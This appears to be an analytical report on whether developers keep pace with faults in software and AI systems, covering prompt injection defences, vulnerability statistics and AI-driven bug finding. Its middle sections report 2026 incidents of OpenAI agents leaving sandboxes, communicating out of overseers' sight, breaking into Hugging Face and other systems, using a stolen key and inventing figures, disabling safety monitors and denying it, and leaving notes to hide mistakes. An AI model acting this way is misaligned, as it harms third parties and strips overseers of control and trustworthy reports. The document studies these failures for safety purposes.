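Training models to resist prompt injection may also have side effects. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After its context was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI believes this training might have caused the behaviour, but it is not certain. If it is right, a patch for one way of leaking email introduced another, which would be a clear regression.

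### Repair at the root

Security engineers have dealt with planted commands before, in an attack called *SQL injection*. Many websites keep their data in databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into such a command, the visitor can type part of a command where the site expects a name, and the database will run it.

The repair is called a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command in advance with blanks for the data, and the database treats whatever fills a blank only as data. The repair doesn't depend on detecting dangerous input, so it works for every input, no matter how many are possible.

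In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. He argues that prompt injection may never have a repair equivalent to the one for SQL injection, because a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. For example, a recruiter's system might ask a model to score a CV and include the CV in the prompt. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as data.

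Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, mark the outside text, or try to detect attacks. David C accepts that these methods help. Microsoft found that marking the outside text made injection harder. But all of these methods are attempts to add a distinction that the model does not enforce. He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

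He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He thinks developers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what can happen when it does. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

The argument is stronger evidence that safety can't be guaranteed than that failures will be frequent. With enough training, a model with no built-in boundary could still obey so few planted instructions that most people would accept the risk. People have no such boundary either, and they run businesses despite scams. But attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods tailored to each, and broke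 most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. A low rate in a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence of a low rate against determined attackers.

The history of SQL injection also qualifies the comparison, because a complete fix removes a fault only where someone installs it. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked around 2010, because few websites had protected themselves. It took a decade of break-ins to bring about safer defaults. The developer of a single widely used model has no complete fix, but it can deliver a partial one to every user at once, as OpenAI did with Atlas.

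### What limited access costs

David C recommends a rule from a discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends you an email can't read your other messages or send mail in your name, so an agent that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

The table applies different levels of access to an email assistant, assuming that it has no other way to send data out.

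| Access after reading a stranger's email | Worst result of a planted instruction | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Can read and send all mail | Sends private messages to an attacker | None |
| Can read all mail but only write drafts | Writes a misleading summary or draft | Checking and sending every message |
| Can read only that email | Misrepresents that email | Finding related messages and writing the reply |

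The strictest limits on privileges would have prevented the resignation letter, but they would also prevent the assistant from checking the calendar to answer "Are you free on Tuesday?" Much of an agent's value comes from combining private information, outside text and the power to act, and limiting privileges means giving up at least one of these for some tasks.

OpenAI gives Atlas users similar but milder advice. It recommends leaving the agent logged out of websites when a task allows it, checking its confirmation requests carefully, and giving it specific tasks instead of telling it to do whatever their email requires. Each suggestion makes the agent somewhat less convenient. A logged-out agent can compare flights but can't change a booking. Confirmations protect people only if they read them, and somebody who has approved 50 harmless requests will probably read the next one less carefully.

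Other designs are meant to restore the separation outside the model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, presents one of the first major ones. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the outside text but can't use any tools, so it can only return information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break a set policy, such as sending a private document to an address taken from a stranger's email.

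On a standard set of simulated tasks, this design completed 77%, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles money or private files. The design protects the agent's actions, but a stranger's email can still make the second model return a false date or a misleading summary. It also works better for tasks that a program can plan in advance than for open-ended ones, where the agent has to read a page before it can choose its next step.

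These designs come closest to fixing the underlying problem, because their guarantee does not depend on recognising hostile wording. Retraining against new attacks is still useful for what these designs don't cover. David C also recommends logging an agent's actions, since an attacker will usually need several attempts and the failed ones may serve as a warning.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

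Agents can also go beyond their instructions when no outsider has planted anything. This happened at OpenAI in 2026, during internal training and testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe a failure, a repair and a recurrence within days.

The agents were supposed to work in *sandboxes*, isolated computers that limit what a program can reach. In May, some began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. One team at the company noticed around that time. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, an alert led responders to the activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

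On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the service made it unavailable. Over the next two days, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. Staff also reported one of the flaws to the service's maker. The leaders of this response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

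The agents were communicating and reaching the internet again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that it already had.

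### The same fault or a new one

According to the technical report, the agents used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability after the repair. A security engineer would therefore count this as a new fault. The staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and nothing suggests those repairs failed.

The July repair fixed some of the software weaknesses but did not change the agents' behaviour. The agents still looked outside the sandbox for help with tasks they could not do, and still shared what they found. In this report's terms, that tendency is the fault in the model, and each software weakness is only an opportunity for the fault to cause a failure.

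OpenAI's investigation supports this reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board came from that group. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible, and the ones that did most of the damage used an unusually large amount of reasoning. Many already had the answer the test required but continued because they had wrongly inferred that the test would also check how they got it.

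The delay in May probably made the fault worse. The agents that rebuilt the message board ran on a research model that had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. During one of the training runs behind this model, training reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common, and unauthorised communication also increased. Unlike a fault in ordinary software, a fault in a model that is still training can grow before anyone repairs it if the failures earn rewards.

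The message board also created a form of prompt injection without an outside attacker. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Some others refused to take part. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, a weakness close to the one David C describes.

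OpenAI also had safeguards that it had not applied to these tests, some of which it had switched off to measure the model's full abilities. It later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and software that ChatGPT customers get. Large groups of agents can still be a problem after such a reduction. If half of 1,000 agents would otherwise attempt something forbidden, a hundredfold reduction leaves about five, and one success can be enough if the agents share what they find.

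OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from the investigation, so an unfamiliar incident would be a harder test. OpenAI allowed some outside checking, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at its offices examining the agents' conduct for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

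The July case was one of several in which agents found somewhere to communicate. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had used a public wiki as a message board earlier in the year, and that the company had kept quiet about it for weeks. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases, listed in IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). In one, agents had used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, an agent answering a question about a county's earnings used someone's exposed access key without permission and, when that didn't help, invented the figures.

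These cases fit the same pattern of going out of bounds to finish a blocked task, but others do not. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote notes for their own later use that included instructions to hide mistakes from the user. This looks like a different fault, or at least one that better sandboxes would not affect.

### The first pause and its results

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and on 28 August it restarted a large run it had held back longer.

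As part of its new controls, OpenAI separated risky work from the internet and from its other networks. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools. Staff must now pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also began rewarding models for stopping when they recognise that a task is impossible, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that the extra security added about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

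The retraining seems to have had a large effect. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests. Astra, the newer model, never tried and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the older model, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the new safeguards still stopped them.

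It is harder to say how far the repair extends. If Astra made no attempt in 100 tests, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3%. A test built from a known incident also resembles the failure that developers have worked hardest to remove. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results less informative.

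OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The monitor can prompt a ChatGPT user to review an action, but when a company uses the model through its own software, the task stops.

### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, a research model in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes OpenAI's report in detail. The company looked for similar cases and found that other agents had also reached outside services in this way. Its monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. Staff had also misread some alerts because they assumed that an agent that didn't get the information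 it was looking for hadn't got past the restrictions.

The opening was new, and the model had a different task from those in July. There is no report that it broke into anyone's systems. But it again went outside its limits to complete a task, so this is probably another failure from the same broad fault. OpenAI had restarted its large training run 23 days earlier, with the new controls in place.

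Detection was much faster in September than in July. In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to them. In September, the monitor flagged the incident after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took much longer. It continued for about two and a half hours, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic stop had failed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to the most severe alerts, so it may not have covered this one, but the delay shows that a fast monitor is of limited use unless its alerts can be acted on equally fast.

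OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training that model. This is an expensive form of rollback, but it means OpenAI doesn't have to prove that further training has removed a habit the model had already learned.

By 26 September, OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. A developer can keep pace with repairs by pausing training, which slows the creation of new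 problems, but only while it is willing to accept the delay.

### Events since October

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had groups of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so the program's users went unprotected for months.

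The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) then reported that, on 3 and 6 October, two agents doing internal coding work disabled or removed safety monitoring, and that one of them, which ran on Astra, denied it. OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed other instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal would suggest a fault much like the earlier ones, in which an agent pursues its task and ignores limits that get in the way. A tendency to evade monitoring would be more worrying, because OpenAI relies on monitoring to detect the failures that its other safeguards miss. Either way, Astra's perfect result on the test built from ExploitGym did not carry over to ordinary coding work.

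More old incidents came to light. In June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found this only on 11 August, 54 days later, and told the Australian government after another 30 days. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reports two more incidents that OpenAI rated critical but did not discover or disclose for months. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

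California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the company ignored earlier warnings and admitted to at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented and says that it has added safeguards and published technical reports. Even if the number is right, many of the cases could come from the same few faults. The autumn's disclosures also don't show that agents were getting worse, because OpenAI had begun reviewing its agents' past activity after July, and a company that searches its records will find more incidents than one that waits for complaints.

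In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

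Barring internet access during training follows the NCSC's advice, because it limits what an agent can do even if the agent misbehaves. OpenAI can accept that restriction in its laboratory but can't impose it on Atlas, whose users want an agent that reads the web and acts on what it finds.

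## Long-run counts of failures and fixes

A few months of incidents can't show whether repairs are leaving a system with fewer faults. ChatGPT is only about four years old, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it many times. Conventional software has much longer records. People have been finding and patching faults in some programs for decades, and public databases list each reported security vulnerability with a date.

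### Does old code run out of faults?

A security patch reveals to attackers where the hole was, and they can then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2005) asked whether finding and patching holes improves software enough to justify the effort. He used dated reports from a public vulnerability database to test whether discoveries slowed as programs aged. He found no substantial improvement, and could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for many years.

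Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found a more hopeful result in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for checking their code for security holes. They studied 15 versions released over 7.5 years and traced each vulnerability to the version that introduced it. They called code *foundational* if it was older than the first version studied and nobody had changed it since. Foundational code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the first version studied. There was strong statistical evidence that reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over the period. But the decline was slow, as the median lifetime of a foundational vulnerability was at least 2.6 years. An earlier analysis, Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability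 Hunting*, used less data and made the decline look earlier and faster than it was.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla did not find a decline, but that does not show there was none, because a slow decline is hard to detect in a short list. If the rate of discovery halves between the first and second halves of a record, a standard test (at the 5% level) will detect the fall only about 30% of the time with 20 vulnerabilities, but about 93% of the time with 90. Ozment and Schechter could also use the code itself to date when each vulnerability was introduced, so faults in new code did not hide the decline in old code.

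Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. Under the *k*/*t* law, a program can become more reliable while the rate of discovery stays constant, if searching grows fast enough. The constant rate that Rescorla could not exclude is therefore compatible with improvement.

OpenBSD's newer code made up 39% of the lines and contained 38% of the vulnerabilities found, although people had had less time to search it, so it was probably no safer than the old code. Shi, Zou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, using a longer record of OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. Both became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

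XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* compared many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs from version to version, though individual projects had strong upward or downward trends. Two well-kept projects are therefore not enough to support a general conclusion.

### The number of people looking

In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers. Developers and companies then gave the neglected project far more attention. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, monthly code changes had tripled and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. OpenSSL almost certainly did not become more dangerous in those years, and the study concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may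 only mean that nobody has looked hard for them.

*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) tested the economists' assumption that fixes become rarer as vulnerabilities run out. It used 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. A falling count of fixes could therefore mean that fewer vulnerabilities were left or that fewer people were fixing them.

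It also matters whether the people searching are new. Many companies run *bug bounty* programmes, which pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), by Maillart and colleagues, used public records of these programmes and found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly with each find, and rewards did not rise enough to make up for it. Researchers therefore had good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. A company learned more by attracting new people than by keeping the same ones, presumably because each person uses a limited set of methods and soon finds most of what they can reveal.

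If that is right, a particular method of searching runs out only of the failures it can find. The decline in Firefox up to 2020 would then be weak evidence of what a new method, such as the one Mozilla tried in 2026, might find.

### AI tools in long-patched software

Early in the year, Mozilla began using Anthropic's Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in Firefox, a browser that experts had tested for more than two decades. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes the first results, which included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April.

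The developers of curl and of the Linux kernel also received far more valid reports than before. Curl is a program for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion devices, and the Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. The table uses each project's own unit. A CVE is an entry in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

| Project and count | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
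| Firefox, security fixes per month | 17 to 31 in 2025 | 423 in April |
| curl, vulnerabilities per year | 24 in 2016, still the record in mid-2025 | 81 by November |
| Linux kernel, CVEs per release | about 500 | about 1,200 in version 7.0, nearly 2,000 in 7.2 |

The monthly Firefox figures, which Willison transcribed from a chart, add up to 258 fixes for all of 2025. Mozilla fixed over one and a half times as many in April 2026 alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) breaks the April total down by source. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 bugs and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing. Excluding the bugs Mozilla found with AI leaves about 78 fixes, still more than three times the monthly average for 2025, though some of the outsiders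 were probably using AI as well.

Many of these faults were serious and old. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, although it gives that rating to certain kinds of memory error without checking whether an attacker could exploit them. One published example was 15 years old and another was 20. Fuzzers had been running on some of the affected code for years.

The kernel's figures need more caution because its maintainers give a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security. TechSpot and Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* (2026) both took the figures from a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of those maintainers. Reports to the kernel's security list are separate evidence. Willy Tarreau wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that the list had received two or three a week about two years earlier, but was receiving five to ten a day by March 2026,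 most of them correct.

CVE counts also depend on how vendors record bugs. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 internally discovered bugs under three CVEs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, say that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug it finds internally. If all 316 had been memory-safety bugs, the same release would now add 316 to the count instead of three. They warn that CVE counts alone don't reliably measure security, partly because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves.

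### Separate searchers, same faults

Tarreau also said that every day he now saw two people report the same bug, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. People were finding the same things with the same tools, often on the same day.

Duplicate findings help estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one team finds 40 vulnerabilities, a second team working separately also finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's vulnerabilities. If it also found half of all the vulnerabilities, there are 80 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. But teams with similar tools miss similar faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Duplicates suggest that people are working through the faults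 that current tools can find, but they are little evidence of what a better tool would find.

They also help to show how often different people independently find the same security hole, which Rescorla (2004), in an email on *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, called an open question. The answer matters because repairing a hole does little good if no attacker would ever have found it. Rediscovery now seems common for holes that AI tools can find. An attacker with the same tool could probably find them too, so repairing them is worthwhile even if thousands of others remain.

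Curl's experience is a warning against relying on one searcher. In May 2026, its lead developer received the results of a Mythos scan. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan claimed five vulnerabilities, of which his team confirmed one. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over 8 to 10 months, and he thought that new faults were slowly becoming harder to find. Yet curl's next release, in June, fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities, including one that was 25 years old. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) quotes a count by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. AISLE credited itself with six of the 18, the next most successful AI company with three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each. The company has an interest in that comparison, but the 18 vulnerabilities are real, and they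 show that many remained after the nearly clean scan in May.

### A burst or a lasting rise

If the tools are clearing a stock of old faults, the counts should fall once few are left. Mozilla was confident in April that they would. Its *The zero-days are numbered* argued that the ways into a browser are many but finite. It said attackers had the advantage because a human expert could spend months finding one hole that no machine could find. Mozilla expected that advantage to shrink because it had found no kind of vulnerability that people could find and Mythos could not, and it wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

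People were still finding new Firefox vulnerabilities in autumn. Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote in November that many recent Firefox releases had contained more security fixes. That month, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mythos had found 271. We'd expect a lower count if fewer vulnerabilities remained, but different companies ran the two searches with different models, and nobody has published how much effort went into either one.

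The figures for curl show no decline either. Its developers published roughly 36 vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg puts the total confirmed by November at 81, about 45 more in less than five months, even though the project refused all reports in July to give its maintainers a rest. The October release alone fixed 22 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

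The age of the faults can't settle the question, because old faults were already common before the surge. Half of the vulnerabilities reported in curl before then were more than about six years old (Stenberg, 2025, *more views on curl vulnerabilities*). Programmers also keep adding new faults, since curl's developers make about 11 changes to its code a day.

I find a series of bursts more plausible than a single burst or a permanently higher rate. In the fuzzing experiments, each further vulnerability took more effort to find, but the method stayed the same. Here, people start a new search with each stronger model, and falling prices let more people run the old searches. If stronger models keep coming every few months, the bursts could overlap and look like a lasting rise. Less than a year of data is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

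The more important change may be in the kind of fault that remains. Stenberg wrote in May that every curl vulnerability of the previous few years had been low or medium in severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. In September, Anthropic's scanner found another high-severity one. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on the victim's computer, but only if the victim uploaded a file of roughly the right size and several other conditions held. When the same scanner reported 45 vulnerabilities in November, curl's team confirmed five, all of low severity. It judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and the other four reports were wrong or described something that wasn't a bug.

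Many of these findings depend on combinations of settings that no real program uses. In *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, Stenberg says that there are almost infinitely many ways to combine curl's options, and that AI tools keep trying them and tend to find problems no user ever ran into. This is fairly direct evidence that searching a larger input space turns up more faults, but that many of the additional ones cause almost no failures in use.

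### Repairs that remove a whole class

Mozilla also recorded a repair that worked on faults nobody had reported. Several outside researchers had escaped from Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which the browser's privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla changed the design so that nobody can alter those templates by default, rather than patching each escape separately. Its staff later saw many attempts to escape by this route in the logs of the AI search, all of which failed.

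No single change of this kind would have been enough for curl. People often urge its developers to rewrite it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Stenberg estimates that a language like Rust would have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities of 2026. The other 67 were mistakes a programmer could make in any language.

Fixes can also lead to further discoveries. Stenberg reports that as soon as the curl project announces a set of vulnerabilities and their fixes, researchers give them to AI models to search for similar mistakes nearby or omissions in the fixes. This is useful if they report what they find, and it quickly tests whether a fix removed the fault or only one case of it.

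### Counts for AI systems

Chatbots have no good equivalent of OpenBSD's foundational code, and people have not spent 20 years looking for flaws in any single system. Retraining a model may change every parameter, and a new model may share little with the one it replaces. Users' reports on one version can still help with later ones, because weaknesses such as flattery and obedience to planted instructions have persisted from model to model.

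Researchers do count incidents. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents from it for 2024, compared with 149 for 2023. This is a rise of 56%, but the number of recorded incidents is roughly

number of uses × failures per use × share of failures that get recorded.

If the database recorded the same share of failures in 2024 as before, the failure rate per use would have fallen by 22% if use had doubled, or risen by 56% if use hadn't changed. The database would look the same in either case. It also covers many products, so a new kind of product adds incidents even if no existing system gets worse.

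The share of failures that gets recorded clearly changed in 2026, when OpenAI began searching its agents' past activity, so any count by date of disclosure will rise steeply that autumn.

Developers' bug bounties provide a different kind of count. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and other bad outputs from the main programme it launched in 2023, saying they were not discrete bugs that could be fixed directly. The number of rewards it paid therefore measured security flaws in OpenAI's websites and accounts, not faults in its models. Bounties for jailbreaks have been narrower in scope and have run for less time. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers are more informative than most because the company published the number of attempts as well as successes.

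### How long experts need

Another way to allow for effort is to measure how long skilled people take to find the next failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, does this for safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, but that the time needed had grown. For biological misuse, it rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later.

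This is the best public sign that the next failure in an AI system can become harder to find, but it rests on only two models, and luck has a large effect on how long a search takes. If the two models were equally hard to break, and each search had the same chance of success every minute, the second search would still take at least 42 times as long as the first in about 1 comparison in 43. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Repeating the search with several separate teams would give a much better estimate.

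Seven hours is also not long for a determined attacker, and the figure applies to the methods those experts used at the time. Years of fuzzing had made new Firefox vulnerabilities hard to find, until a new method made hundreds of them easy to find. Automated attackers could likewise make flaws in a model's safeguards easy to find, so the institute would need to repeat its tests with new tools as well as on new models.

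### What keeping pace would mean

Whether developers are keeping pace depends on how many new faults people find each month, how long fixes take, what share of fixed faults come back, and how many people encounter a fault before the fix reaches them.

The first three determine the backlog. Suppose that people find *F* new faults a month, the team makes *R* repairs a month, and a share *s* of the repairs fail. The backlog stops growing only if

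*R* × (1 − *s*) ≥ *F*.

With 30 new faults a month and one repair in five failing, the team has to make at least 37.5 repairs a month to keep up. The average number of open faults is the number of new faults a month, *F*, multiplied by the average number of months a fault stays open, including any time added by failed repairs. If faults stay open for two months on average, about 60 are open at any time.

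A backlog can grow while users become safer. Suppose a team learns of 50 faults in a month, of which ten affect 10,000 people a month each and 40 affect five each. If the team repairs only the ten common ones, it adds 40 to the backlog but cuts the number of people affected from 100,200 a month to 200 (assuming nobody encounters two of the faults). For this reason, the number of people exposed is the most important of the four, but a fault that could cause a disaster needs separate treatment no matter how few people encounter it.

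A browser's users, unlike a chatbot's, stay exposed to a fault until they install the update, and in the meantime the repair may help attackers. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that AI is shortening the time between the publication of a patch and a working attack, and that Mozilla has seen signs that the GLM-5.3 model can use Firefox patches to develop attacks. Mozilla has released updates more often since September. Stenberg's team, by contrast, began handling minor faults in public in October, which gives attackers slightly more time but lets more people help.

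No AI developer whose repairs earlier sections describe has published all four measures.

| Measure | What developers have published |
|---|---|
| New faults per month | Sangfor reported 15 new threats in two months. Anthropic gives vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts for one set of safeguards. |
| Time to repair | Sangfor gives 16 to 24 hours per update. OpenAI gives times for individual incidents, such as about 24 hours for the GPT-4o rollback. |
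| Share that come back | No figure. OpenAI says that it retests old jailbreaks. |
| People exposed before repair | No figure. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave the dates and the total number of weekly users. |

Fix times for a few chosen incidents are a poor substitute for an average. The missing percentages would take fairly little work to produce. A developer that already stores each reported failure as a test could run all of these tests, along with reworded copies, on every new version and publish the percentage that fail again.

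The definitions would have to stay fixed. In 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting reports for a month and raised the standard for calling something a low-severity vulnerability. Both were reasonable ways for a small, exhausted team to cope, and the maintainers were open about them. But both also reduce the number of new vulnerabilities recorded, and an AI developer could appear to keep pace with new failures by doing the same.
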